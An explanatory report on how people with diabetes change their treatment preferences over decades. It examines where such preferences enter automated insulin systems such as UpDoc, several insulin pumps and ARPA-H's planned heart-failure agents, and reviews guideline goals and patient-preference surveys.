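# Changing Patient Preferences in Automated Diabetes Treatment

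## Diabetes treatment as a decision spread over decades

Diabetes is a group of chronic diseases in which the blood carries too much glucose, the sugar that cells use for energy. A patient may notice little from day to day, but over years high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys, nerves and blood vessels. Treatment lowers glucose to prevent that damage, and it usually lasts for the rest of the patient's life. Patients do most of the work themselves, including taking tablets, injecting insulin, watching readings and planning meals. Over decades, they can change their minds about how much of this work is worth doing.

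Software now handles part of diabetes treatment through automated insulin delivery, in which a pump, a glucose sensor and a control program adjust insulin without a command for each dose. Bellini (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* that this is becoming the standard approach for people with type 2 diabetes who need insulin, and that a fourth system may soon join the three already cleared for them. The American Diabetes Association (2025) removed several conditions that patients previously had to meet before starting on such a system in the 2026 edition of its yearly guideline, the Standards of Care. The control program needs a target, but one that suited a patient in the first year may not suit her in the fifteenth. Somebody has to decide whether the program should follow what she wanted at the outset, what she wants now, or what she will probably want later.

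### The disease and its treatment

Insulin is a hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the patient must take it by injection or pump to stay alive. In type 2 diabetes, the pancreas still makes insulin, but the body responds to it weakly, and the pancreas often becomes less able to make enough over the years. Type 2 accounts for more than 90% of diabetes cases worldwide, according to *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management*. Treatment for type 2 tends to start with a few measures and add more over time, which leaves considerable room for the patient's preferences.

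Doctors judge glucose control mainly by HbA1c (A1C in American usage), a blood measure of average glucose over the past two to three months, given as a percentage. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2024), the glucose chapter of the 2025 Standards, equates an HbA1c of 7% with an average of about 154 mg/dL (8.6 mmol/L), and 9% with about 212 mg/dL (11.8 mmol/L). Someone whose glucose swings between very high and very low can have the same HbA1c as someone whose glucose hardly moves, so many patients also wear a continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor that reports time in range, the share of the day with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

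Damage to small blood vessels can cause blindness, kidney failure or loss of feeling in the feet, where an unnoticed wound may lead to amputation. Damage to large vessels can cause heart attacks and strokes. Treatment can also cause hypoglycaemia, which is blood glucose low enough to be harmful. Clinicians define it as a reading below 70 mg/dL and consider a reading below 54 serious. The main cause is insulin, along with some older tablets, such as sulfonylureas, that make the pancreas release more of it. A mild episode causes sweating and shaking, and the person needs to eat something quickly. A severe one can cause a fall, a fracture, a disturbed heart rhythm or cognitive impairment, and these may do more harm in older age, according to *Preparing to Meet the Needs of a Growing Older Adult Population*.

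When HbA1c drifts upwards, the doctor usually intensifies treatment by adding a drug or by raising a dose step by step towards a target (titration). For fit older people at high risk of heart disease, Sinclair, Al-Banna and colleagues (2026), in *Personalised Approach to the Management of Older People with Type 2 Diabetes*, recommend starting with metformin, a tablet with a low risk of hypoglycaemia. Next, they recommend SGLT-2 inhibitors, which make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine, and then GLP-1 receptor agonists, mostly injections, which reduce appetite. Sulfonylureas and insulin are a last resort. Late in life, the doctor may instead reduce or stop glucose-lowering treatment (deintensification), typically because the patient has grown frail, eats less or has begun to have episodes of hypoglycaemia.

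Doctors now choose the newer drugs (SGLT-2 inhibitors and GLP-1 agonists) partly to protect the heart and kidneys, whatever the patient's HbA1c, according to *Paradigm Shifts in Diabetes Management* (2026), a review of the 2026 Standards. A patient who gives up a strict glucose target may therefore still have good reason to keep taking these drugs.

### Burdens now, benefits later

Treatment burden, meaning the effort, discomfort, side effects and worry that come with treatment, starts with the first prescription. The benefit is avoiding damage that may be two decades away for someone without complications at diagnosis.

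The classic evidence comes from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, which randomly assigned people with type 1 diabetes to intensive treatment (average HbA1c about 7%) or standard treatment (about 9%). *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* reports that intensive treatment cut the development and progression of eye, kidney and nerve disease by 50–76%. After the trial, the difference in HbA1c between the groups shrank and then disappeared, but the intensively treated group kept its advantage over two decades of follow-up. In type 2 diabetes, the UK Prospective Diabetes Study compared average levels of 7.0% and 7.9% in people who had not had the disease for long, and its long-term follow-up also found lasting protection against most small-vessel complications.

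The early years of treatment therefore have a disproportionate effect on long-term health. A patient who lets her glucose run high at 50 and changes her mind at 65 probably cannot recover all the health she gave up. If she works hard to control it for fifteen years and then eases off, she seems to keep some of the benefit.

Lowering HbA1c also has diminishing returns. Going from very high to moderate levels prevents the most complications, and going from 7% to 6% prevents some more, but far fewer in absolute terms. Professional bodies disagree about how intensively to treat patients in this lower range. The ADA's committee sees no need to deintensify treatment for someone between 6% and 7% who has a low risk of hypoglycaemia and a long life expectancy. According to *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, a digest from the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American College of Physicians concluded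 in 2018 that doctors may cut back treatment below 6.5%, because it found no evidence of clinical benefit there and some evidence of harm. The disagreement is partly about data and partly about whether a small, distant benefit is worth the daily burden of treatment, since even a modest burden can outweigh it. A patient is at least as well placed as a committee to judge whether it is worth it.

### Goals for older patients

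The ADA's 2026 Standards, released on 8 December 2025, were still the current edition in the first week of December 2026. The general goal for adults remains an HbA1c below 7%, with glucose in range for more than 70% of the day, according to *Paradigm Shifts in Diabetes Management*. Diabetes & Primary Care's *The 2026 ADA Standards of Care* (2025) describes an updated figure that varies the goals by age, frailty and health status, and a new stepwise framework for older people that includes simplifying and deintensifying treatment.

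The ADA groups older adults into three categories by health. The definitions below follow the 2025 edition. The HbA1c goals come from the 2023 edition, as NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reported them.

| Health of the older adult | What the grade means | HbA1c goal |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Few chronic illnesses; thinking and daily function intact | Below 7.0–7.5% |
| Complex or intermediate | Several chronic illnesses, or trouble with two or more tasks such as shopping or managing money, or mild to moderate cognitive impairment | Below 8.0% |
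| Very complex or poor | Long-term care or end-stage illness, or moderate to severe cognitive impairment, or trouble with two or more basic activities such as washing or dressing | No figure; avoid symptoms of high and low glucose |

Sensor goals loosen in the same way. In the 2025 edition, older adults need to spend only half the day in range, but no more than 1% of the day, about 15 minutes, below 70 mg/dL. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* reports that a 2026 guideline has the same figures for frail patients. HbA1c recommendations vary between organizations. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults* reports that, for frail patients, the American Geriatrics Society suggests an HbA1c below 8% and the US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense recommend 8–9%. The American College of Physicians advises against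 any HbA1c target for patients whom doctors expect to live less than ten years. The reasoning is much the same throughout. Older people suffer more harm from the drugs and, as an earlier NEJM Clinician digest put it, have less time to benefit from tight control.

In the 2025 text, the doctor first picks a goal based on the patient's health and function, then considers adjusting it and brings in the patient's preferences through shared decision-making, in which the two settle the plan together. Under one recommendation, the patient's preference and the professional's judgement can support a goal below 7%, provided the patient can reach it without frequent or severe hypoglycaemia. The recommendations on looser goals and on deintensification refer instead to life expectancy, harms and burdens. On that wording, a healthy 60-year-old who wants stricter control has a clearer claim than one who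 is tired of treatment and wants to ease off. The word "burdens" does leave some room for preference, since probably only the patient can judge how heavy they are.

Doctors seldom reduce treatment even when HbA1c is well under the goal. *Diabetes Medications Adjustments for Older Adults Lower Than ADA Guidelines* (Drug Topics, 2026) describes a Cleveland Clinic study of the records of 89,987 people aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes. The researchers set HbA1c ceilings of 7.5%, 8% and 9% for patients in good, intermediate and poor health, and counted a patient as below goal when HbA1c was more than 1.5 percentage points under the ceiling. Nearly half the patients (48.4%) were below goal. Doctors deintensified treatment for 16.9% of that group in 2023, up from 9.4% in 2019. The results were similar among patients taking sulfonylureas or insulin, for whom a low HbA1c is more worrying because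 these drugs can cause hypoglycaemia. The researchers suggested several explanations, including quality measures that reward uniform targets, doctors' reluctance to cut back, and patients' own preference. Prescribing records don't show which patients wanted to continue their treatment and which were never asked.

### One patient from 45 to 75

Joan, a hypothetical patient, is 45 when a routine blood test reveals type 2 diabetes, with an HbA1c of 8.2%. Her father lost a foot to the disease, and she tells her doctor she wants strict control. Metformin and long walks bring her HbA1c under 7%, and a second drug at 51 keeps it there. At 57 these treatments are no longer enough, so she starts insulin and soon begins using an automated pump.

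By 60 Joan is tired of the treatment. She has no complications and can expect to live another twenty years or more, but she has had two frightening lows, the sensor alarm wakes her at night, and she cannot eat out with friends without doing sums. She tells her doctor that she would rather run at 8% and think about something else. The doctor has seen patients get used to insulin after a year or two and stop minding it, and Joan may or may not do the same by 63.

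At 75 she has heart failure and arthritis, and her son does her shopping and pays her bills. Her health now counts as complex on the ADA's grades, and a goal just below 8% suits her medically. She asked for a similar figure at 60, when she had no medical reason for it. If she did get used to the pump in the meantime, she may now be reluctant to give up the strict target.

### Body, beliefs and values

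A choice of treatment combines how likely various outcomes are with how much each of them matters. In symbols, the worth of a treatment *t* to a patient whose body is in state *b* is

W(t) = Σ P(o | t, b) × v(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, such as blindness at 70, an injection every evening or low blood sugar at night. P is the chance of each outcome, and *v* is its value to the patient, which is negative for anything she would rather avoid.

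Changes in the body, including in life expectancy, alter P. Joan at 75 may dread blindness and dislike injections as much as she did at 45, but looser treatment can still be right for her because slow damage has less time to develop and a fall has become more likely. But older patients do not always need less treatment. Sinclair and colleagues describe some frail patients who have lost so much weight that their glucose returns to normal by itself. They also describe frail, obese patients who have become more resistant to insulin, and advise continuing intensive treatment for them. Maltese, Karalliedde and colleagues (2026) point out in *Type 1 diabetes, ageing and frailty* that frailty can also recede.

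Beliefs are the patient's own estimates of P, and they can change while her body and her values stay the same. Suppose Joan at 60 concludes from fifteen years without complications that she was never at risk. She will want less treatment, but only because she misjudges her risk, and a good explanation should make her want her earlier level of treatment again.

Values are the *v* in the formula. Suppose instead that Joan understands the odds as well as her doctor does, but now cares more about an undisturbed night than about a somewhat lower risk of eye disease at 78. She has made no mistake that an explanation could correct. Only a change in values like this one is a change of preference in the strict sense.

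Getting used to treatment can involve a change in the outcome or a change in the patient's values. Joan's injections may hurt less with practice, which changes the outcome, or she may stop caring about pain that is as bad as ever, which changes her values. Either way, she will probably tell the doctor that she doesn't mind the injections any more.

### Past, present and projected preferences

Past preferences are what the patient wanted earlier, present preferences are what she wants now, and projected preferences are what someone predicts she will want later. The labels depend on the date of the decision. When Joan is 60, her past preference is for strict control, her present preference is for 8% and fewer interruptions, and her projected preference may be for strict control again, once the pump has become routine.

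A projected preference is one that a person does not hold yet and may never hold. It exists only as a forecast, whether Joan, her doctor or a computer program makes it. It is easy to confuse with a present preference about the future, such as Joan's wish at 45 to be able to see well at 70. Projected preferences are awkward to forecast because what Joan will want later depends partly on what the system does now. If the pump keeps to the strict target, she gets the practice that might reconcile her to it. If it eases off when she asks, she may never get used to strict control, and at 63 she may be glad to have given it up.

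## Finding where a preference enters an automated system

Joan's wish to run at 8% can affect her treatment only through a setting that somebody can change. Most of a dosing program's inputs are facts about her body, such as her weight or this morning's glucose. A few settings also depend on what she cares about. The most important is the glucose target, which determines how much burden she accepts now for protection later. The target alone doesn't show how it was chosen, since a range of 80–130 mg/dL could be what Joan asked for, what her doctor thought right for a woman of her age, or the manufacturer's default.

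Tracing a preference means finding out who chooses each setting, when they choose it, and what changes it afterwards. For products already in use, much of this information is in regulators' summaries and manufacturers' guides.

### UpDoc, from the treatment plan to the dose

UpDoc is a phone app, with a website for clinicians, that manages insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in December 2025 through the 510(k) route, under which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For UpDoc, that device was d-Nav, an older dose calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows how the work is divided, and the company's summary, which FDA (2025) released with the clearance letter, has more detail on the dosing.

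The clinician first writes a treatment plan on the website. It covers the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose, the glucose targets, and what the patient should do about high or low readings and symptoms. Some plans use only long-acting (basal) insulin, usually injected once a day. Others use mixed insulin twice a day, or add a mealtime injection to the long-acting one. Because this choice affects the number of daily injections, it matters to patients who dread needles, even though it looks purely medical.

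The patient reports glucose readings, insulin taken, meals and symptoms from home by voice, text or keypad. A program in the cloud compares the readings with the target and calculates the next dose. The size of the change depends on how far the readings are from the target and how intensive a plan the clinician prescribed. No single change exceeds 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. The program can increase the dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, and can decrease it daily.

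Suppose Joan uses UpDoc instead of a pump, takes 20 units a night, and wakes with glucose averaging 160 mg/dL. If her target range is 80–130, the program will raise the dose by up to 4 units at a time under the default limit. If her target range ran up to 170, the program would leave the dose alone, even though her body and readings were the same.

A language model handles the conversation. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics concludes from the FDA summary and an UpDoc patent that the dose logic is in a separate clinical algorithm. The FDA requires UpDoc to keep that logic deterministic in future updates, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

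| UpDoc setting | What preference it can carry | Who sets it | What changes it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of plan | How many injections a day are tolerable | Clinician | The clinician edits the plan |
| Glucose target | Protection later against lows and effort now | Clinician, starting from the company's defaults | The clinician edits the plan |
| Adjustment rule | Reaching the target fast or cautiously | Clinician, within default limits | The clinician edits the plan |
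| Maximum dose | How much insulin the patient will accept | Clinician | The clinician edits the plan |
| Next dose | None of its own | Program | Readings, insulin taken, meals, symptoms |

The sources are less clear than the table about how freely the clinician can choose the glucose target. The FDA's decision summary lists glucose targets among the settings a clinician configures, while the company describes a fixed range that comes with the plan the clinician picks, such as 80–130 mg/dL. Perhaps the clinician chooses the target by choosing the plan. Either way, the patient has no direct control over it.

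The FDA approved a list of changes that UpDoc may make without applying for clearance again, including adjusting the default range for fasting glucose. The company must tell users about such changes. The FDA's summary leaves open whether a new default would apply to patients who already have a plan. Anyone judging the product should ask, because a busy clinician may well accept whatever number is already there.

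Joan can tell the app that she is tired of all this, but the company's list of patient inputs includes only glucose, doses, meals and symptoms, not changes of mind. If the app classified her tiredness as a symptom outside the plan, it would lock and tell her to seek medical attention.

### The Stanford trial

The company did no clinical testing for the clearance. The relevant trial is older and tested a forerunner that ran on an Amazon smart speaker. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (2023), Nayak, Vakili and colleagues randomly assigned 32 adults with type 2 diabetes at four Stanford clinics to the voice program or usual care for eight weeks. Each clinician approved a starting dose, a goal range for fasting glucose and a rule for adjusting the dose. Patients using the program then checked in daily for about two minutes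 and received insulin dosing instructions.

Half the patients in the program group reached their goal within 15 days, while fewer than half of those in usual care reached it in the full 56 days. By the end, 13 of 16 patients in the program group had good control, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. The program changed doses an average of 7.3 times per patient. Clinicians in the usual-care group made an average of 1.6 changes, and their patients' fasting glucose rose by 23 mg/dL. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from adjusting the dose at all, whether a person or a program does it. Neither group had any severe hypoglycemia.

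The trial by Nayak and colleagues provides good evidence that software can reach a glucose target quickly, but almost none about whether the target was right for the patient. It counted a dose as optimal once average fasting glucose over three days met the clinician's goal. The patients also began with an average HbA1c of 9.6%, a level at which people would usually accept more insulin whether they wanted strict control or an easier life. Their choices would differ at lower levels, around 7% or 8%.

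Nayak and colleagues asked patients about their emotional distress from diabetes, scored from 0 to 20. Distress fell by 1.9 points with the program and rose by 1.7 without it. This is some reassurance about burden, at least over eight weeks, although the program did not use the answers. Clinicians also edited the plan once for 4 of the 16 patients. Three of those edits changed parameters such as the target range or the maximum dose, so clinicians do edit targets when they are paying attention. The researchers do not report whether any of the edits began with a patient's request.

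### Targets on insulin pumps

Automated insulin delivery gives the patient more say, because she can change some of the settings herself. How much more depends on the brand.

Omnipod 5 recalculates insulin every five minutes towards a glucose target that the FDA calls "user-customizable". Users could originally choose a target from 110 to 150 mg/dL. An update that reached US users in June 2026, according to Fierce Biotech, added a target of 100. The maximum is still 150, and there are six settings in steps of 10, according to RTTNews.

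The iLet has three glucose targets: Lower (110 mg/dL), Usual (120 mg/dL) and Higher (130 mg/dL). The PANTHER Program, which produces guides to these devices for clinicians, describes the target as the only adjustable setting. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System HCP Guide* explains that a user may choose a different target for sleep. The iLet calculates everything else from the user's weight, glucose and meal announcements.

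Users can't enter their own glucose target in Control-IQ+. In ordinary use, the program steers glucose towards 112.5–160 mg/dL. A sleep setting narrows this range to 112.5–120, and an exercise setting changes it to 140–160, according to the description of the original Control-IQ on diaTribe, a diabetes news site. Users do enter their usual insulin, how much insulin they need for a given amount of carbohydrate, and how much one unit lowers their glucose.

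| System | What the user can choose | What the program fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | One of six targets, 100–150 mg/dL | The insulin delivered every five minutes in automated mode |
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, with a separate target for sleep | All doses, including the size of mealtime doses once she announces a meal |
| Control-IQ+ | Ordinary, sleep or exercise setting, and the figures for her insulin needs | The glucose range that belongs to each setting |

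A preference can enter through a setting with an unrelated name, so anyone tracing one has to look at what each setting does. For example, pregnant women with type 1 diabetes need tighter glucose control, and Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology is the First and Only AID System Available for Pregnancy* (2026) advises them to run the sleep setting from midnight to 11:59 pm, seven days a week, because it uses a stricter range. Tandem also tells them to adjust the figures for insulin needs. If someone changed those figures because of a personal preference, the next clinician may mistake that preference for a physiological need.

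None of these pumps suits Joan's request well. An HbA1c of 8% corresponds to an average glucose of roughly 183 mg/dL, and no target here goes above 160. Actual averages tend to sit above the target because meals raise glucose, so an Omnipod set to 150 might take her part of the way. An iLet would still aim for 130 at most. Beta Bionics' *iLet Follow-Up Visit Guide* lists only glucose patterns, such as glucose that drifts low overnight, as reasons to move the target, and it describes the highest setting as seldom necessary. Recent changes have mostly been towards stricter control. Brown and colleagues tested a modified Control-IQ with a lower range, which required changing the software.

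But 8% may poorly represent what Joan wants, which is fewer frightening lows, unbroken sleep and dinner without arithmetic. A higher target might help with the lows. The alarm that could wake her has its own settings on the sensor. Whether she has to do arithmetic at dinner depends on the brand of pump, because iLet users describe a meal as usual, more than usual or less than usual, while Control-IQ users count carbohydrates. So her preference about dinner was either considered or missed when somebody chose the pump.

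### Weekly advice from a glucose sensor

Most people who take insulin for type 2 diabetes have no pump. For those on one injection a day, researchers at the University of Virginia developed an algorithm that reads two weeks of data from a glucose sensor and recommends a dose for the following week. The university's *New CDT Algorithm Can Better Manage Type 2 Diabetes, Study Finds* (2026) reports a trial in which 30 people adjusted their insulin for 16 weeks, either by following the algorithm's recommendations or by checking their own blood glucose. The share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 54.1% to 75.3% with the algorithm and from 50.2% to 55.3% without it. Novo Nordisk, which makes the insulin used in the trial, paid for the work, and the researchers want longer and larger studies.

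MedPath's registry entry *The Effect and Safety of a Novel CGM-Based Titration Algorithm* describes an algorithm that adjusted the dose towards a glucose target. The researchers judged it by time in range. The entry mentions a "personalized target" but doesn't explain how the target was personalized. It could have been based on the patient's glucose pattern, risk of lows or wishes, and a designer who reads such a phrase should find out which. The listed outcomes cover glucose, safety, device faults and how often the investigators accepted the recommended dose, but not whether the patients wanted it.

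Patients can always take a different dose from the one the software recommends. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describes a trial in which people with type 1 diabetes used an adaptive mealtime calculator and an ordinary one for twelve weeks each. They accepted 78.7% of the adaptive calculator's recommendations and 93.5% of the ordinary one's, and they cut the adaptive doses by more. The review attributes this to adherence and trust. Some patients may have wanted slightly higher blood glucose or known they were about to go for a walk, but the dose alone doesn't show which reason applied. UpDoc also records the insulin a patient actually takes. The FDA calls this record adherence data, a term that makes it easy to mistake a preference for a lapse.

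### Ranking drugs by what the patient wants

Software can take a patient's preference as a separate input. One published method does this to choose a second-line drug, the one a doctor adds when the first is no longer enough. It scores each candidate drug on three factors: how well the drug works and what side effects it has, how likely the patient is to develop each complication, and what she says she wants, such as avoiding daily glucose testing. The method puts the three factors on a common scale, multiplies them, and ranks the drug with the highest score first.

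The evidence on drugs came from 301 randomised trials with 219,277 participants. The researchers ran the method on 1,107 people with type 2 diabetes from a US national health survey. The method tended to rank GLP-1 agonists or long-acting insulin first for patients at the highest risk of small-vessel damage. It commonly recommended SGLT-2 inhibitors or DPP-4 inhibitors, both tablets, for those who wanted no injections or no daily testing, and the cheap sulfonylureas for those worried about cost.

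Moving people from a sulfonylurea to the recommended drug gained them an expected 0.036 quality-adjusted life years over ten years of treatment, equivalent to about 13 days in full health. This modelled figure reflects all three factors together, so it doesn't measure how much the preferences alone contributed.

The method is still a useful contrast with UpDoc and the pumps. If Joan stops minding injections, her doctor can change that one answer and see whether a different drug ranks first. With UpDoc, the doctor would first have to work out which clinical settings reflected her dislike of needles. Her answers still go out of date in the same way, though, because the method ranks the drugs once and has no part in what happens over the next ten years.

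### ADVOCATE and continuous management

The nearest step towards software that continuously manages a chronic disease is in cardiology. In September 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, chose the teams for a programme to build AI agents that care for people with heart failure between visits. It has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year, out of $62.7 million over four years. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc are each building an agent for patients and have 24 months to submit one to the FDA. Stanford University is building an agent to supervise the others.

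According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page, the agents should be able to change medications, appointments, diet and exercise on their own, and the agency hopes to extend the approach to all chronic conditions. Heart failure suits such agents because patients need four classes of drug, which doctors introduce over months while raising the doses. Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, reports that only about 1% of eligible patients in major registries were on target doses of at least three of the four classes.

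Two of the teams have kept UpDoc's division of labour. Atman's language model talks with the patient, while a deterministic engine with more than 9,000 explicit criteria makes the clinical decisions. UpDoc will check each action its agent proposes against clinician-approved protocols. A preference would therefore have to be in those criteria or protocols to affect the drug treatment.

ARPA-H's announcements do not mention a point where a patient's preference enters the system. The agency expects fewer deaths, fewer days in hospital and better adherence, all of which most patients would welcome. But better adherence is a doubtful measure of success for a patient who has thought about a fourth drug and decided against it. The supervising agent, as ARPA-H describes it, will check for unsafe recommendations and for behaviour outside known conditions, so it would not be checking for a safe increase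 in a drug that the patient no longer wants.

At 75, Joan has heart failure as well as diabetes, and could one day have an agent for each. Somebody would then have to tell both agents that she wants less treatment.

### Whether an untouched target serves a past preference

UpDoc, the pumps and the Virginia algorithm all adjust the dose repeatedly as the body changes, but none of their documents describes a target that changes because the patient has changed her mind. The target stays the same until someone edits it, though this alone doesn't show that it serves a past preference by default. If Joan had used UpDoc from age 57 to 60, with an increase possible every ten days, the program could have raised her dose about 110 times without any check on whether she still wanted the same target.

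UpDoc brings in a clinician when there are signs of medical trouble. Repeated dose decreases trigger a clinician's review, and worrying readings or symptoms can prompt the app to send the patient to a clinician. A patient who holds a steady 7% but is sick of the effort shows no such signs, so the better the software controls her glucose, the fewer occasions there are for anyone to ask her about the effort.

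The second half of the claim is too strong, because a target preserves a past decision, and that decision reflects the patient's preference only if somebody asked her at the time. If the clinician accepted a default or copied a guideline goal, the software may be following a preference the patient never held. An unchanged target is also weak evidence of what the patient wants now, and how weak depends on who can edit it. An Omnipod user can change her target herself at any time, so if she leaves it alone for three years, she may be content with it or may have forgotten it. An UpDoc patient has to go through her clinician, so an unchanged target is even weaker evidence that she is content with it.

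None of these products appears to require a review of the target on a set date. Tandem Diabetes Care comes closest with its advice to reassess settings every two weeks in pregnancy, but that is a response to glucose patterns. Beta Bionics' guide for clinicians on follow-up visits also emphasizes glucose patterns. UpDoc logs every change to the treatment plan, so a clinician can see how old a target is. If a system doesn't record that date, any review schedule is hard to follow.

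### A checklist for the tracing

1. List every setting that affects the dose, the number of injections or the interruptions to the patient's day. Include the choice of product, and go by what a setting does, whatever its name.
2. Mark which settings only describe the body and which also depend on what the patient values.
3. For each setting that depends on values, note who chose it (patient, clinician or company), on what date, and whether anyone asked the patient.
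4. Check that the available options include what she wants. If they stop short of it, asking her will not help.
5. Write down what can change the setting itself, separately from what changes only the dose.
6. Find out who can alter the defaults, and whether a new default reaches people already using the system.
7. Take one sentence a patient might say, such as "I would rather have fewer injections", and follow it through the system until it changes a setting or gets lost.
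8. Look for a review date. If there is none, name the person who will notice when the setting is out of date.

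## Establishing how preferences shift over the course of the disease

How often somebody should review Joan's glucose target depends on how much patients' preferences change over the years, and on what makes them change. The ideal study would ask the same people with diabetes the same questions every year or two, from diagnosis into old age, but nobody appears to have run one. Researchers have instead compared patients at different stages of a disease, followed the same patients for some months, or let people try several treatments before choosing. These studies give a fair idea of which preferences go with which circumstances, but much weaker evidence of how often any one patient changes her mind.

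### Duration, severity and experience

El Masri, McGuire and colleagues (2022) conducted the widest search, reported in *Dynamics of Patient-Based Benefit-Risk Assessment of Medicines in Chronic Diseases*. They screened more than 25,000 records on how patients weigh the benefits and risks of their medicines, in diseases from diabetes to cancer, and kept 105 studies that compared patients by length of illness, severity or past treatment. In 85 of these studies, preferences varied with at least one of those factors.

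| What differed between patients | Studies | More accepting of risk, cost or inconvenience | Less accepting | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years since diagnosis | 23 | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Severity of the disease | 51 | 29 | 13 | 9 |
| Treatment experience | 58 | 37 | 10 | 11 |

Time since diagnosis is a poor predictor of patients' preferences, since about half the studies that looked for a link found none. El Masri and colleagues suspect that time affects preferences mostly through the changes that come with it, such as worse symptoms, more drugs and more side effects.

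Sicker patients were usually willing to take bigger risks for a treatment that worked. People with inflammatory bowel disease, for example, accepted more risk when their condition worsened. This pattern may not apply as well to type 2 diabetes, where HbA1c can climb for years without the patient feeling much.

Preferences shifted most clearly with treatment experience. People who had already used injections minded them less, and people who had tried several treatments cared more about whether a drug worked and less about convenience. But those who had suffered side effects became more cautious. Patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had been through severe side effects valued low toxicity over more time before the cancer progressed. Joan at 60 has injected for three years, which should make her more accepting of insulin, but her two frightening lows should make her more wary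 of it. The review doesn't show which effect will be stronger.

These counts give a study of 11 people the same weight as one of 14,033. Two thirds of the studies had between 101 and 500 participants, so their subgroup comparisons could easily miss a real difference. But researchers who compare subgroups and find no difference may leave the comparison out of their paper, so the figure of 85 out of 105 probably overstates how changeable preferences are.

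A more serious problem is that all 105 studies questioned patients at a single point in the disease instead of tracking their preferences over an extended period. If a survey shows that patients who inject insulin are less bothered by injections than those who don't, injecting may have changed their minds, or patients who hated needles may have refused insulin in the first place. Comparing older and younger patients has a similar problem, because they also grew up in different decades and heard different advice from their doctors.

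*The effect of diabetes complications on health-related quality of life* (Alva, Gray and colleagues, 2011) used repeated questionnaires from 3,380 patients in the UK Prospective Diabetes Study. Quality of life varied more than twice as much between patients as it did within one patient over time, and comparing patients at a single point in time exaggerated the effect of complications. Quality of life differs from preference, but using a single survey of different patients to infer how preferences change over the disease risks the same error.

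### Choice surveys of people with diabetes

Much of the evidence specific to diabetes comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose repeatedly between described treatments. The researcher assumes that each treatment has a worth to the respondent of

U = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

where each *x* is a feature, such as the risk of nausea, each β is the weight of that feature, and ε covers whatever the features leave unexplained. The survey can only reveal the weights relative to the size of ε. If one group answers less consistently than another, all its weights shrink, even when its priorities are the same. For that reason it is safer to compare the ratio of two weights across groups than to compare a single weight.

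In *Evaluating Preferences of Hospitalized Diabetes Patients for Hospital-Wide Glycemic Control Programme*, a survey from Nanjing, Dai, He and colleagues (2024) analysed the choices of 157 people with type 2 diabetes who were in hospital for another illness. The programmes differed in the share of patients who reached good glucose control, the type of treatment, the frequency of glucose checks, the side effects, the staff in charge and the cost. The table shows the weight patients gave to a programme with 80% of patients in good control (compared with 40%) and to an insulin pump (compared with tablets). The last column divides the second weight by the first, ignoring the minus sign.

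| Group | Patients | Weight on 80% control | Weight on a pump | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 or under | 30 | 3.33 | −2.11 | 0.63 |
| Aged 41–65 | 102 | 1.76 | −1.13 | 0.64 |
| Diabetes for 1 year or less | 21 | 1.51 | none reported | |
| 2–5 years | 45 | 2.70 | −2.02 | 0.75 |
| 6–10 years | 34 | 0.73 | none reported | |
| More than 10 years | 57 | 3.08 | −3.21 | 1.04 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that younger and newly diagnosed patients care most about control. The weights on control fall by almost half between the first two age groups, but the ratios between the weights are nearly identical, so the two groups may have had the same priorities and differed only in how consistently they answered. As disease duration increases, the weight on control rises, falls and rises again, and it is highest among people who had been ill longest. That group also had the strongest dislike of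 pumps relative to control, which doesn't fit the expectation that patients come to accept insulin over time. Only 25 patients were 66 or over, and they chose mainly by which staff would look after them and how often somebody would test their glucose.

In a Dutch survey designed to compare age groups, de Vries, de Vries and colleagues (2015, *The Role of Patients' Age on Their Preferences*) asked 151 people with type 2 diabetes to imagine that one drug had failed to control their blood pressure. In each of ten questions, they could add one of two further drugs or neither. Of the 45 people aged 75 or over, 67% added a drug at least once, compared with 84% of the 106 younger people (P = 0.017).

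The younger and older groups gave similar weights to the factors behind their choices, although the choices themselves seem to suggest that willingness to be treated declines with age. Both groups cared most about the effect on blood pressure, then about side effects, then about the risk of dying within five years. Only the weight for blood pressure differed significantly, at −0.09 per unit of pressure in the younger group and −0.06 in the older (P = 0.043). With eight comparisons, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will reach this level by luck.

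The same coefficients show how each group traded longer life against side effects. Cutting the five-year risk of death from 13 to 9 in 100 raised a treatment's value by 0.98 for the older patients and 0.87 for the younger. A 10 in 100 chance of side effects lowered it by 1.08 and 1.56, respectively. Taken at face value, the older group was more willing to accept side effects to live longer, though neither difference was statistically significant. These results don't support building a program on the assumption that patients over 75 care more about comfort than about living longer.

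The largest of these surveys, from Germany, compares stages of treatment but does not break down results by age or duration. In *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment*, Fischer, Sadler and colleagues (2025) questioned 292 people who took only metformin and 291 who had added a second drug other than insulin. One of the researchers works for Novo Nordisk, which sells such drugs. The two groups had similar preferences, except that those on a second drug were keener to lose weight and more averse to gaining it.

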